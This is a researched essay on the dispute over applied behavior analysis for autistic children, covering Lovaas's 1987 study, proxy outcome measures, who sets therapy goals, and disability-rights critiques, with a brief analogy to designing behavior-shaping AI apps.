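# Whose judgment defines success when AI changes people's behavior: the case of the autism therapy dispute

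## How autism therapy came to aim at typical behavior

Applied behavior analysis (ABA) is a family of therapies that change behavior by arranging what comes before and after it, mainly through rewards. Therapists use it mostly with autistic children, and for much of its history they judged success by how closely a child came to resemble other children. Many autistic adults, including some who went through the therapy, reject that aim. Their long-running dispute with clinicians and parents is an example of a more general problem, in which some people try to change how others behave and those others do not agree that the change is an improvement. Companies face the same problem when they build behavior-shaping AI, meaning systems whose purpose or effect is to change how their users act.

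Brian Rodewald, a software engineer who grew up in Virginia, had ABA on and off for about ten years from 1999, as part of a school effort to keep autistic children in ordinary classrooms. In WHYY's public radio story *How a therapy once seen as a victory for autistic kids*, he describes a "behavior sheet" on which a teacher or therapist marked every day whether he had made eye contact and stayed in his seat. Check marks earned him small prizes, and frowny faces lost him things he liked, including the use of his computer at home. The adults around him considered him a success because he entered middle school doing work beyond his grade level. Rodewald says that eye contact is still close to painful and uses up the attention he needs for listening, and that the years of therapy left him with complex post-traumatic stress.

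That is one man's account, and it cannot show how common such harm is. But he is not the only autistic person who has trouble with eye contact. In interviews for *Deliberate and Self-Conscious Adaptation of Eye-Contact by Autistic Adults* (2024), one participant said he could look someone in the eyes for a few seconds but couldn't speak until he looked away. Trevisan and colleagues explain in *How do adults and teens with self-declared Autism Spectrum Disorder experience eye contact?* (2017) that therapists wanted eye contact because they assumed a child must attend to the instructor before any real learning can take place. The sheet had no place to record that, for Rodewald, eye contact got in the way of learning.

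Autism is a lifelong condition of brain development that involves restricted or repetitive behavior and difficulties with social communication. The latest US estimate in the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025) is that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds has it. The repetitive behavior includes rocking, pacing and hand-flapping, which autistic people call stimming and often find calming, though some forms, such as head-banging, are dangerous. Support needs vary enormously, so any general verdict on the therapy has to cover very different people. Rodewald travels alone through Europe. When Jodie Singer started ABA just before her third birthday, she could not answer yes or no to an offer of juice, and a change of activity could set off an hour of violent tantrums. Her mother, Alison, who also spoke to WHYY, credits the therapists with teaching Jodie to make her wants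 known and with toilet training her in a weekend.

### How the therapy works

ABA rests on operant conditioning, the principle that what follows a behavior changes how often it recurs. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021), a defense of the field by behavior analysts, parents and autistic people, defines three terms. Reinforcement is any event after a response that makes similar responses more likely, and punishment is any event that makes them less likely. Extinction means withholding a reward that used to follow the behavior, as when a teacher stops paying attention to tantrums. All three terms refer to effects, so a sticker is a reinforcer only if the child then does more of whatever earned it.

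A therapist first chooses a target behavior and defines it precisely enough that two observers would count it the same way, such as "looks at the therapist's face for five seconds" rather than "better eye contact." The therapist then gives a cue, waits, and prompts the child if there is no response. In *Improving social gaze behavior in fragile X syndrome* (2018), a study of children with a genetic condition that affects development, the therapists waited five seconds and then pointed toward the eyes. If that failed, they added a spoken reminder, and after that they held an open hand on either side of the child's face, without touching it, to turn it toward them. A long enough look earned praise and tokens, and the therapists adjusted the required length as training went on. Wendy Ross, a developmental pediatrician, described an older and starker version to WHYY, in which a child got an M&M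 for each ten-second look, did this ten times, worked on a different goal, and then went back to looking.

Every attempt by the child is recorded. *The impact of a telehealth platform on ABA-based parent training* (2022) scored video of play sessions and counted children's prompted and unprompted looks separately. Unprompted looks rose in all the children after their parents learned how to teach eye gaze. The unprompted count matters because the last step is to fade the prompts, gradually withdrawing help until the child performs without it, and then to check that the behavior also appears with other people and in other places. If it does, the therapy has worked by this standard, but the count rises in the same way whether the child finds looking easy or painful.

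Much of today's practice looks gentler than the M&M drill. In the 1980s and 1990s, therapy began to shift from highly structured drills toward teaching during play and everyday routines, according to the *State Medicaid & Children's Health Insurance Program Applied Behavior Analysis Toolkit* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees public health insurance. The behavioral principles and the reliance on data stayed the same.

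### The 1987 study

Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, began using these methods with autistic children in the 1960s. Many doctors then blamed autism on cold parents, and autistic children usually ended up in institutions. Leaf and colleagues, two of whom worked with Lovaas for years, recall children who were restrained 24 hours a day to keep them from injuring themselves. Lovaas cited a follow-up of 63 autistic children in which 1.5 percent had reached normal functioning and more than 60 percent lived in hospitals or other protective settings. Given those prospects, wanting a child to join an ordinary classroom was an ambitious and humane goal.

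Lovaas made his name with the 1987 study *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Young Autistic Children*. He hypothesized that a special, intense learning environment, covering most of a child's waking hours, would let some autistic children catch up with their normal peers by first grade. Nineteen children, all under four when they enrolled, had an average of 40 hours a week of one-to-one treatment for two years or more, from student therapists and from parents the project trained. Nineteen others had the same kind of treatment for ten hours a week or less. A second comparison group of 21 children came from another research team's sample and had no contact with the project.

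| Group | Children | One-to-one treatment from the project | Reached "normal functioning" | Mean IQ at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive treatment | 19 | about 40 hours a week | 9 | 83 |
| Minimal treatment | 19 | 10 hours a week or less | 0 | 52 |
| Outside comparison | 21 | none | 1 | 58 |

These are large differences, and the examiners who gave the follow-up tests did not know which group a child belonged to. But Lovaas did not assign the children at random. Parents protested against random assignment and he had ethical objections to it, so a child went into the intensive group unless the project was short of staff at the time. Lovaas compared the two treated groups on 20 pre-treatment measures and found them similar, except that the minimal-treatment children were about six months older when they started. This makes a biased comparison less likely, but the groups could still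 have differed in ways he did not measure.

The treatment also included punishment. Therapists first responded to aggression and self-stimulation by ignoring the behavior, using time-outs and teaching an alternative; as a last resort, they shouted "no" or slapped the child on the thigh. Lovaas tested the punishment on eight children by withholding it and then introducing it. Unwanted behavior fell only slightly and unsteadily until punishment was introduced, when the drop was sudden and lasting. He thought it unlikely that anyone could reproduce his results without punishment. Leaf and colleagues reply to critics that Lovaas had used electric shock only in the 1960s, against life-threatening self-injury, and that the project gave up spanking by the late 1970s. But therapists used the slap more widely than the shock. In Lovaas's test, it followed self-stimulation and noncompliance as well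 as aggression, and his definition of self-stimulation included harmless behavior such as hand-flapping and lining up objects.

Lovaas counted children as successes, and gave them the top score, if they had an IQ in the normal range, completed first grade in a normal class and went on to second grade. Twelve of the 19 had normal-range IQs after treatment, but only nine, or 47 percent of the group, also got through an ordinary first grade. That percentage became the widely cited result.

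### How "indistinguishable" became the goal

While arguing that school placement is a good measure of progress, Lovaas mentioned almost in passing that school staff described the nine children as "indistinguishable from their normal friends," a phrase that became famous. He was more guarded than many who later repeated it. In the same passage, he asked whether the children had truly recovered from autism and acknowledged that they might have remaining deficits that teachers and parents could not see.

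Critics soon accused Lovaas of overstating the outcome. In *Clarifying Comments on the Young Autism Study*, Lovaas, Smith and McEachin (1989) attributed part of the criticism to doubt that anyone could overcome autistic children's deficits at all, and defended the study's control groups. The dispute was about whether the therapy had achieved its goal, with the goal itself taken for granted.

In 1993 Catherine Maurice published *Let Me Hear Your Voice*, a memoir of two autistic children who, Maurice wrote, had fully recovered through ABA. According to WHYY, the book spread quickly among parents at a time when the diagnosis seemed to leave little hope of an ordinary life, and early advocates of the therapy told them that it could make children "indistinguishable from their peers." Parents lobbied school districts, insurers and legislators to pay for it. Lovaas had already argued that two years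 of a full-time special-education teacher would cost about $40,000, compared with nearly $2 million for a lifetime in an institution. According to the National Academies, all 50 states had laws or guidance by 2019 requiring certain commercial health plans to cover ABA.

By then the phrase had changed from a remark by teachers into an outcome that families could hope to buy. Some providers still offer it. *The potential benefits of intensive behavioral intervention*, an undated page on the website lovaas.com, tells parents that a sizable minority of treated children "appear indistinguishable from their peers" on social and emotional measures. One provider's advertising does not represent the whole field, and Leaf and colleagues now call the word "cure" particularly problematic and "recovery" possibly so. They say researchers used such terms, including "indistinguishable", for children who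 no longer met the diagnostic criteria for autism. Lovaas's top score in 1987 required an IQ score and a school report, but did not require that a child no longer meet those criteria.

### Objectives, proxy measures and rewards

Lovaas had made two separate decisions. First, he chose the treatment's objective, the outcome it was meant to bring about, which was for a child to catch up with normal peers. Then, because catching up can't be measured directly, he chose IQ and school placement as proxy measures, measurable things that stand in for the objective.

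A proxy measure fails when the score improves but the objective does not. School placement could fail this way because the project's staff influenced it directly. They steered children into ordinary preschools, sometimes withheld the diagnosis, and encouraged a child who became known as autistic to start afresh at another school. After preschool, the schools themselves decided placement. The objective itself can also be wrong, and better testing will not reveal that.

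The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. Autistic critics say that ABA teaches masking, which means hiding autistic traits to pass as typical. Leaf and colleagues answer that this claim is hard to support because the outcome measures are standardized and objective. But a standardized IQ test doesn't measure how much effort a child spends on hiding discomfort. Even if a better test did, someone would still have to judge whether a child who passes through that effort is a success.

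The designer of a behavior-shaping AI makes the same two decisions. The makers of an app that coaches people in conversation, for example, must first choose its goal, which might be to make users feel more at ease or to make strangers find them more agreeable. An autistic user might want the first and resent the second. The makers must then choose a measure that software can log, such as seconds of eye contact on camera or a listener's rating. If they train the app to raise that measure, it will coach users to do whatever raises it, even if that doesn't serve the goal.

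The word "reward" can cause confusion because it has different meanings in ABA and machine learning. In ABA, the reward goes to the child. In machine learning, it usually means the score that training pushes the system to increase, which the user may never see. The same app may also give the user praise or badges, which are the counterpart of the M&M, so the objective that designers optimize the system for needs to be distinguished from the rewards that the system gives the person.

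ABA's history shows that a therapy's methods can change greatly without a change in its goals. Between the 1960s and Rodewald's school days, therapists went from shocks and slaps to stickers and lost privileges, but they still taught children to make eye contact and sit still. The kinder methods matter a good deal, but they don't settle whether a child should have to look people in the eye.

### The size of the field, and who sets the goals

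ABA is now a very large business. A Wall Street Journal story, *Parents Are 'Flying Blind' in an Exploding Autism-Therapy Industry* (2026), calls it the default treatment for autistic children. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and the related children's program spent $1.94 billion on it in 2021 and $10.1 billion in 2025, according to CMS. About 85 percent of the 2025 spending was for treating autism. These figures exclude private insurance. Autistic recipients averaged 17.33 hours a week in 2025, which was 22 percent more than in 2021 but well under half of what Lovaas's intensive group received. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board (BACB) counted 85,587 certified behavior analysts on July 1, 2026, and 260,174 technicians, who deliver most of the hands-on treatment. Those totals include all certificate holders, wherever they work.

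Formally, the behavior analyst sets the goals. The analyst assesses the child and writes an individual treatment plan listing the target skills, the methods, the weekly hours and the test for when the child has mastered each goal. Parents take part and receive training to continue the program at home. How much say they have over the goals depends on the analyst.

Insurers also influence therapy goals, though less visibly. In Washington State, according to the CMS toolkit, a provider must get the plan authorized before treatment starts, then report progress every three to six months to continue it. A 2026 North Carolina law requires separate approval, renewed every three months, for any plan above 16 hours a week. CMS advises states to look for measurable goals that "target core ASD-related deficits" (ASD is autism spectrum disorder) and for progress on established outcome measures rather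 than ones the provider made up. The agency has good reason to be strict, since audits in several states have found at least $198.4 million in improper payments. But this strictness also makes it easier to get paid for a goal that an analyst can phrase as a deficit and count than for one like "feels less worn out after school."

The child has the least formal say in the goals of therapy. CMS acknowledges autistic critics' complaint that adults may set the goals, and may base them on typical peers rather than on what matters most to the child. Federal rules for home- and community-based disability services require a plan that reflects the preferences of the child and the caregiver. The part of Medicaid that ordinarily pays for ABA has no such explicit requirement, and CMS suggests that states apply the same rule to ABA.

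## The case for letting parents and clinicians set the goals

Children usually begin ABA too young to choose it, as Jodie Singer did. A child of two or three can cry or walk away from a session but can't weigh two years of therapy against what it might make possible at ten. Someone else has to decide, and traditionally the parents do, with advice from a clinician. Parents are legally responsible for a child's care, and if the child never becomes independent, many go on providing it into old age. The National Council on Severe Autism, a US advocacy group, argues in its *NCSA Position Statement* on ABA, adopted in June 2025, that treatment decisions belong to "individuals and families with their trusted teams of professionals."

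Waiting until the child is old enough to decide also has a drawback. If children learn language and daily routines most easily in their first years, a child who starts at twelve can't make up for the delay. The argument depends heavily on that premise. In support of it, Nicolosi and Dillenburger (2025), in *Neurodiversity*, point to people who were diagnosed with autism in childhood and later stopped meeting the criteria. The two behavior analysts report that this outcome is strongly correlated with good early intensive therapy, though part of the correlation could come from children who were always likely to do well. They also interpret the old phrase "indistinguishable from peers" generously, to mean that children had learned enough to make friends and go to school unaided. On this reading, typical behavior was a means to an ordinary childhood.

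Clinicians also know what a particular child can learn next. Parents may want a six-year-old to play as other six-year-olds do. But *Social validity as an interactive process* (Agana, Sidener and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which autistic children mastered play skills more consistently, and carried them over to new situations more often, when therapists matched the skills to the child's level of development instead of age.

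Medical ethics has two main standards for surrogates, the people who make decisions for someone else. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to choose what the person would have chosen, which works for an adult whose values were known before a stroke. A two-year-old has no record of such values, so the best-interests standard applies. The surrogate weighs the benefits and burdens of each option for the child, including new skills, pain and lost free time, and picks the option with the best balance. The surrogate's own convenience does not count. In practice, courts and doctors give parents wide latitude and step in mainly when a choice threatens serious harm.

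Teaching a child to stop at a curb easily meets this standard. Teaching eye contact is harder to justify. The burden is the discomfort and the hours of practice, and the benefit depends on whether looking at people helps the child learn and make friends or only reassures the adults. Reassuring the adults doesn't count as a reason under the standard. But surrogates must still judge what the child's interests are, and the standard doesn't correct a parent who sincerely but mistakenly believes that a child who looks typical will have a happier life.

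### Whose satisfaction the surveys measured

Behavior analysts have had a check on experts' goals since 1978, when Montrose Wolf, one of the field's founders, proposed asking the people concerned whether the goals mattered to them, whether they found the procedures acceptable and whether they were satisfied with the results. He called this social validity. ABAI's *Read & Reflect*, a reading guide from the behavior analysts' association, quotes his view that a program's helpfulness "can be evaluated only by the consumer." This was a large concession to subjective judgment in a discipline that prided itself on counting observable behavior. *Kind Extinction*, an article on gentler ways of withholding rewards, repeats a passage in which Wolf wanted social validity to have "the same status" as objective measurement.

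The behavior analysts Schwartz and Baer later distinguished four kinds of consumer, according to Agana and colleagues. The direct consumer receives the service, in this case the child. Indirect consumers, such as parents and teachers, are strongly affected by it. The third kind is people who regularly meet the family, such as neighbors and bus drivers, and the fourth is the wider community, including a supermarket employee who sees the child using a new skill. Schwartz and Baer thought that the greatest weight could go to the consumers on whom a program's success most depends. With small children that means the parents, who can take the child out of the program.

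Researchers often did not assess social validity. *Model Teachers or Model Students?*, a study of reading lessons for autistic children, cites a review in which only 26.8 percent of 429 articles on single-case experiments included any assessment of it. In autism studies that do, the ratings usually come from parents or the people delivering the therapy, according to *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*. Parents generally get the questionnaire from the team treating their child, which gives them a reason to soften any criticism.

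The pattern extends beyond autism. *A systematic review of mealtime training for caregivers* (2026) found 31 studies that measured social validity. Thirty asked only parents, one asked parents and teachers, and none asked the people being fed. Of the 25 studies that collected opinions of the mealtime intervention, 24 reported favorable ones. Leaf and colleagues concede that autistic people often have no part in choosing the goals in published ABA research, though they add that everyday practice may differ.

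It also matters when researchers ask. Agana and colleagues examined 165 studies that measured social validity, published in the field's leading journal between 2010 and 2020. Researchers collected opinions after treatment in 123 of them and before treatment in only 36. None reported changing anything in response to opinions collected afterward. Those who asked during treatment sometimes changed the procedures but never the goals. Asking early did affect the goals. In one telehealth program, parents rated which self-care skills mattered most for their autistic children, and the researchers added hand washing and applying lotion to the list as a result. That is close to what Wolf had in mind, if the parent is the consumer.

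One accepted way to establish social validity is to compare the treated child's behavior with that of typical peers, without asking for anyone's opinion. The closer the match, the better the result. Agana and colleagues acknowledge that this method has become contentious in autism. That is understandable, because it assumes that treatment should make autistic children behave more like their typical peers, which is the goal critics dispute.

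Children's own answers are also hard to interpret. In *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring*, three autistic boys who had learned to reduce their own repetitive behavior gave mostly positive answers about the experience, but the researchers warn that the boys may have been trying to please them. Together, these surveys are reasonable evidence that parents whose children are in treatment tend to approve of it, but very little evidence of what the children think.

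### Children who cannot be left alone

Amy Lutz, a historian of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, has a 25-year-old son, Jonah, who follows a laminated list of steps on the shower wall. He has learned, with rewards, to pause at the curb instead of dashing into traffic. When agitated, he slaps his head so hard and so often that he is developing cauliflower ear, and his parents are looking for something he could do instead. In *Applied Behavior Analysis in the Crosshairs*, Lutz (2025) asks which of these efforts the people who want to ban ABA would have the family give up. She titled an earlier essay "Who Cares About Eye Contact or Hand Flapping?", and the parents she knows are working on physical safety, communication, toileting and basic life skills.

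Someone like Jonah needs certain skills to be free, so refusing to teach him those skills in the name of acceptance would hardly respect him. A person who runs into traffic needs an adult to hold his arm until he learns to stop, and one who can't say where it hurts may go without treatment for something a doctor could easily fix.

In 2021, an expert commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people with needs on this scale. It applies to autistic people aged eight or older who need round-the-clock access to an adult to stay safe, most of whom would have an IQ below 50 or little or no speech. The best-known estimate, by Hughes and colleagues (2023), is that 26.7 percent of autistic eight-year-olds in the United States have profound autism. As Siegel, Lord and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing a consensus research definition for profound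 autism*, that figure is based only on IQ and speech and doesn't take into account whether a child needs constant supervision.

The size of the group depends heavily on the measure used. *Trends Over Time in the Prevalence of Autism* drew on the same national monitoring network but sorted children by how well they managed everyday tasks. In 2016, 1.2 of every 1,000 eight-year-olds were autistic with moderate to profound difficulties of this kind, or about 6 percent of the autistic children counted. Jill Escher, president of the National Council on Severe Autism, considers the larger figure conservative because it covers only the most severely impaired.

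Siegel and colleagues polled specialists, nearly all of them American, to try to settle the definition. Of the 78 who answered the final round, 76 percent accepted a version that covers people who need adult supervision, have daily-living skills well below their age level, and have an IQ under 50, very little speech, or both. No IQ cut-off alone had enough support in the first round, and 96 percent of respondents agreed that such people struggle to complete IQ tests. Most of the 70 first-round respondents were clinicians or researchers, while seven were family members and two were autistic. Jodie's mother, Alison Singer, co-wrote the paper.

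However large the group is, its needs are a powerful argument for letting adults decide some things. The argument is strongest for goals that hardly anyone contests, such as stopping a child from injuring himself or others, which parents, professionals and autistic adults all give high priority. It is much weaker for drilling eye contact or stopping harmless hand movements. It also relies on professional knowledge that is limited, because researchers have increasingly left profoundly autistic children out of intervention studies, as *Autism Early Intervention* (2024) documents.

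### Who can speak for people who cannot

Unlike the autistic adults who take part in this debate, Jonah can't write essays, answer surveys or run campaigns. Lutz argues that neurodiversity advocates, who regard autism as part of human variation and not in itself a defect, are overwhelmingly mildly affected, and that their preferences crowd out the needs of people who could never join the debate. In an essay for Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy (2020), Lutz reduces the autism community's quarrels to whether parents or autistic self-advocates should decide for those who can't speak for themselves.

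Some prominent figures on the other side have accepted part of this argument. Judy Singer, the sociologist often credited with the idea of neurodiversity, told Lutz that her original thesis was only about people with normal to high intelligence, and said, "I can't speak for severe autism," according to Nicolosi and Dillenburger. Learning Disability Today reports that John Elder Robison, an autistic author, conceded to Lutz that being autistic gave him no special insight into where Jonah would prefer to live.

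Matthew McCoy, Emily Liu, Lutz and Dominic Sisti turned the complaint into a general test in *Ethical Advocacy Across the Autism Spectrum* (2020). They call it partial representation when someone claims to represent a group but properly engages with only some of its members. A charity that claims to represent all autistic people but consults only parents fails the test, and so does a self-advocacy group that consults only people who can type. Autistic adults' testimony is still useful under this objection. Rodewald may know nothing about where Jonah wants to live, but he may still know something about painful eye contact that a non-autistic parent has never felt. Neither he nor Jonah's parents can be certain whether Jonah feels it too.

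Some autistic people who don't speak appear to testify by spelling with a helper. In facilitated communication, the helper steadies the person's hand or arm over a keyboard. In newer methods, the helper holds up a letterboard and the person points to letters. The dispute is over who composes the message, because a helper can steer a hand or tilt a board without realizing it. Researchers tested facilitated communication in the 1990s by showing the helper and the speller different pictures, and the typed answers typically named what the helper had seen. Lutz, a firm opponent, calls facilitated communication "thoroughly discredited."

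Supporters of letterboards reply that nobody touches the speller, but pointing can still follow a helper's cues. They also say that a test run by skeptics is a bad setting for an anxious person, which is fair. Still, a speller who can answer questions when the helper doesn't know the answer has a much better claim to be the author. Typing independently, or using a speech device without a helper, doesn't raise this doubt about authorship.

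If assisted spelling is authentic, some of the people Lutz describes as voiceless are speaking for themselves and others are refusing to listen to them. If it isn't, anyone who relies on it is taking instructions from the helper. Parents disagree about whether it is authentic. Lutz traces the hope that a typical mind lies hidden behind the disability through decades of parents' memoirs. Virginia Breen, one of the more recent memoirists, believes that facilitated communication reached such a mind in her daughter.

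### Parents' own interests, and what parents say

Parents are not the people whose behavior the therapy aims to change either. A parent benefits from a full night's sleep or a trip to the supermarket without stares whether or not the child gains anything. The title of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) raises the question of who benefits from all autism interventions, including speech therapy and medication as well as ABA. Many parents are aware of the problem. Those in *What do parents of nonverbal and minimally verbal autistic children think*, a study of attitudes to genetic research, felt they had to be their child's voice even at the risk of misrepresenting the child.

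Clinicians have interests too. The National Academies leave a client's weekly hours to the behavior analyst, with input from the family and the client, but the analyst's employer earns more when the hours go up. The Council of Autism Service Providers, a trade association, now publishes the field's treatment guidelines and also defends the therapy against critical press coverage. These interests don't make the advice wrong. Surgeons profit from the operations they recommend, and patients still want a surgeon's opinion on whether an operation will work, though they are less inclined to let the surgeon decide whether they should want the result.

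Parents also disagree among themselves. *Parent perspectives on services available to autistic children in Canada* (Caven, Hamdani and colleagues, 2026) reports on 87 parents who rated three services in 2022, whether or not their own child had used them.

| Service | Parents who rated it | Goals fit their values | Methods fit their values | Median acceptability (0 to 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational therapy | 87 | 78.2% | 75.9% | 40 |
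| Speech-language therapy | 78 | 85.9% | 83.4% | 41.5 |
| ABA | 77 | 31.2% | 29.9% | 28 |

Nearly half the parents disagreed that ABA's goals fit their values, most of them strongly. One wrote that its purpose was to train children in acceptable behavior "so other people aren't made uncomfortable." Another thought it was meant to reduce negative behaviors and build the skills for an independent life. A third, who called the therapy controversial, had seen it work quickly after twice-weekly occupational and speech therapy had achieved little or nothing. Most parents agreed that ABA can teach new skills, so they disagreed largely about what it should teach.

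Parents whose children had received ABA gave it a median score of 30, compared with 25.5 among other parents. Using the therapy may have improved the opinion of parents who had heard bad things about it, or parents who disliked the idea may never have signed up. Some parents had clearly been listening to autistic adults, and one mentioned that people who had been through the therapy often consider it abusive.

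This was a small, self-selected group, recruited partly through social media and autism organizations. Most were women, most had incomes above $100,000, and twelve of the parents were autistic. Caven and colleagues also don't separate the answers by how much support a child needs, so few of these parents may be in Lutz's position. By contrast, in an earlier Ontario survey that they cite, 80 percent of parents said they would choose ABA for their child. If parents set the goals of therapy, those goals will vary between families, and many families will reject typical behavior as a goal for the same reasons that autistic critics do.

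## The disability rights case against making people appear typical

Parents who reject typical behavior as a goal share much of their reasoning with disabled activists, who first applied it to buildings and jobs. Under the medical model of disability, the problem lies in a person's body or brain, and professionals should treat it or train the person to make up for it. Under the social model, which disabled people in Britain developed in the 1970s, much of the disadvantage comes from surroundings designed for other people. For example, steps keep a wheelchair user out of a library, and a ramp lets her in without any medical treatment.

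An autistic person's surroundings are largely other people. The autistic writer Cos Michael complained in *Thinking Person's Guide to Autism* (2018) that "communication works both ways, yet it is us who are expected to adjust." In *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* (2024), Allen, Mellon and colleagues apply the medical and social models to a child whose repetitive movements limit where she can go. The usual approach is to reduce the movements, but under the social model the therapist might teach the people around her to accept them. Allen and colleagues, who all work in ABA, say that most American services follow the medical model to meet insurers' requirements.

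Neither model covers every case. An accepting school would not stop Jonah Lutz from slapping his own head. The dispute is mostly about behavior such as hand-flapping, where adults could try to change either the child or the way other people react.

### "Nothing about us without us"

The neurodiversity movement often traces its beginnings to *Don't Mourn for Us*, an essay that the autistic activist Jim Sinclair addressed to parents in 1993. In a passage that Allen and colleagues quote, Sinclair called autism "a way of being" that nobody can separate from the person. Parents who wish the autism away are therefore, in Sinclair's view, wishing for a different child. The movement that followed claims that autism is part of human variation and that autistic people are a minority entitled to equal treatment. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, because someone who hates being autistic and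 would take a cure still has a right to a say in treatment.

South African disability activists popularized the slogan "nothing about us without us" in the early 1990s, and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network uses it as its motto. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, turned much of the slogan into law. Article 4 requires governments making laws, policies or other decisions about disabled people to "closely consult with and actively involve" them, including disabled children, through the organizations that represent them. Article 7 gives disabled children the right to express their views on everything that affects them and to get help in doing so. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity.

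These duties are weaker than the slogan. A government must consult, but it does not have to agree. Article 7 also makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, so a child has no veto. The convention binds governments, not individual therapists, and the United States signed it in 2009 but never ratified it. It also does not settle which organizations can represent someone like Jonah.

### Ne'eman's argument about passing

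Ari Ne'eman, who co-founded the Autistic Self Advocacy Network and now teaches health policy at Harvard, applied these ideas to the way researchers score treatments. In *When Disability Is Defined by Behavior, Outcome Measures Should Not Promote "Passing"* (2021), he notes that doctors have no blood test for autism, so they diagnose it by behavior, such as limited eye contact, an unusual tone of voice or repeated movements. To judge whether a treatment worked, researchers often check for the same traits afterward. A child with fewer of them gets a better score, and a child with few enough no longer qualifies for the diagnosis. Anyone who measures success by that score makes appearing typical the goal, perhaps without meaning to.

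A child can raise the score by overcoming a difficulty, for example by learning to ask for help, but also by masking, which Ne'eman calls passing. He argues that passing is harmful and cites studies that link it to poor mental health and suicide risk, though a link alone doesn't show which causes which.

He also argues that therapy can become "teaching to the test," where practice at appearing typical displaces the skill that mattered. Therapists teach eye contact as a part of communication, but autistic people often show attention in other ways. If they learn less from faces than other people do, looking at a face may only distract them.

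Ne'eman also objects that training autistic children to appear typical accommodates stigma. Hand-flapping usually causes trouble only because of how other people react, and training a child to stop doesn't change those reactions. He compares this to operating on people with Down syndrome to make their eyes look typical, a practice he says people now consider barbaric.

Ne'eman therefore concludes that the burden of proof should be reversed. In his view, clinicians should avoid asking anyone to pass as non-autistic unless this is necessary to prevent harm and is the least onerous way for the autistic person to prevent it. Treating self-injury easily meets this standard, whatever the person's level of disability, but satisfying a parent's wish for a normal-looking child does not. Autistic people may still decide to pass on a particular occasion, for example to avoid prejudice, but he thinks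 this should remain a personal choice and never become a measure of whether treatment worked.

Ne'eman's main example is a checklist of repetitive behavior that researchers adapted from one for obsessive-compulsive disorder and used as the primary outcome in clinical trials. It includes hand-flapping, lining up objects, drawing things of special interest and rereading the same material. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder find their repetitions distressing, while autistic people generally repeat things for pleasure or to calm themselves. On this checklist, a drug that stopped a child from rereading a favorite book would appear to have helped. Ne'eman would have researchers either keep only the harmful behaviors on the list or stop using it to judge progress.

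Even if hiding a trait did no harm, researchers could not use a count of traits to distinguish a child who communicates better from one who only appears to. Such counts still have some value, because the diagnostic criteria for autism include real difficulties with communication, and a child who overcomes some of them should get a better score. Researchers would have to decide which items describe harm, and Ne'eman admits that this might take some debate.

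Ne'eman has since gone further, calling ABA "potentially harmful in any situation." *Questioning the growing use of an autism therapy that may be ineffective* (Feldscher, 2026), a news item from Harvard's school of public health, quotes the remark, which he made that September for an article on how ABA crowds out more effective treatments. It also says that private centers often press parents to sign up for as many as 40 hours a week, regardless of the child's age or needs.

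In an older Child Mind Institute article, *Controversy Around Applied Behavior Analysis*, Ne'eman did not object to structured early intervention itself, though he thought programs aimed at speech and language might do more good. A reader can accept his 2021 argument about what to measure without accepting the 2026 claim, which depends on evidence about how ABA affects children, whatever its goals.

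### The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's tests

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network has published ethical guidance for every kind of autism service. The group cares more about what happens in a service than what it is called, and acknowledges that some largely ethical services call themselves ABA only because insurance won't cover them otherwise.

Under the guidance, a therapist shouldn't try to change a behavior just because it is autistic, looks different, or is unusual for the person's age. A 15-year-old may therefore go on talking about *Dora the Explorer*. Toilet training and reading are acceptable goals because there are other reasons to learn them. The therapist should also consider whether something other than the person's behavior needs to change. A child who has meltdowns under harsh classroom lights needs different lights. Someone who curls up holding her head may have a migraine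 and should see a neurologist.

The autistic person should help set the goals. If she can't make her goals clear, the people supporting her should make their most reasonable guess about what would let her direct her own life, based partly on the wants and needs she shows. The network accepts that adults must sometimes overrule a person, for example to teach someone not to run into traffic. The adults must then explain why the lesson matters and leave the person as much control over the teaching as possible.

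Under the guidance, restraint, seclusion, deliberately unpleasant consequences and any attempt to make a person indistinguishable from others are never acceptable. Therapists may not use food, toys, breaks, attention or special interests as rewards, because the network regards these as basic needs. This rule would eliminate much of ordinary ABA. The network would presumably approve of teaching Jonah Lutz to pause at the curb, since it uses road safety as an example, but it would reject the method if his reward was a snack or a favorite toy. It also warns against anyone who presents an intervention as the only way a person can learn. This advice is generally sensible, but parents whose son runs into traffic may not have time to try several methods.

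### The goal, the method and who decided

Critics of ABA may object to its goals, its methods or who made the decision, and defenders often answer a different objection from the one raised. A girl might enjoy earning stickers for flapping less, but the goal would still be wrong by Ne'eman's standard. A therapist might teach her to do something she badly wants to do, such as use a speech device, but withhold her lunch until she presses the right button. Or a therapist might choose a useful goal and a kind method without asking the teenager, who would rather work on something else.

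NeuroClastic's *Invisible Abuse* separates the first two objections. The essay grants that most therapists don't set out to hurt children and that many use only rewards, but argues that the "underlying goals of ABA have not changed." The Autistic Self Advocacy Network similarly considers what it calls "new ABA" less brutal but no more ethical.

Leaf and colleagues' strongest arguments are about method. They point out that the profession's ethics code at the time required analysts to exhaust reward-based procedures before using punishment, and they want therapy hours set individually for each child. They found no data linking any number of hours to harm, and note that children spend 30 to 35 hours a week in school, although school also includes recess and time with friends.

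Leaf and colleagues cite a review of extinction treatments for self-injury in which half of the participants became aggressive or, for a while, did more of what the therapist was trying to stop. These effects were milder when therapists also rewarded an alternative. Leaf and colleagues admit that researchers in most such studies never looked for trauma. They also advise behavior analysts against promising to abandon all punishment, so they and the network still disagree about method.

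They concede less about goals. They write that ABA should widen people's options instead of enforcing conformity, but that analysts must also prepare clients for a world that is "less accepting than desired," which will probably require addressing stimming. They cite studies in which children who stimmed less went on to play, communicate or do schoolwork more, and report that no review of this research found harm. This is weak reassurance because the researchers so rarely asked the children.

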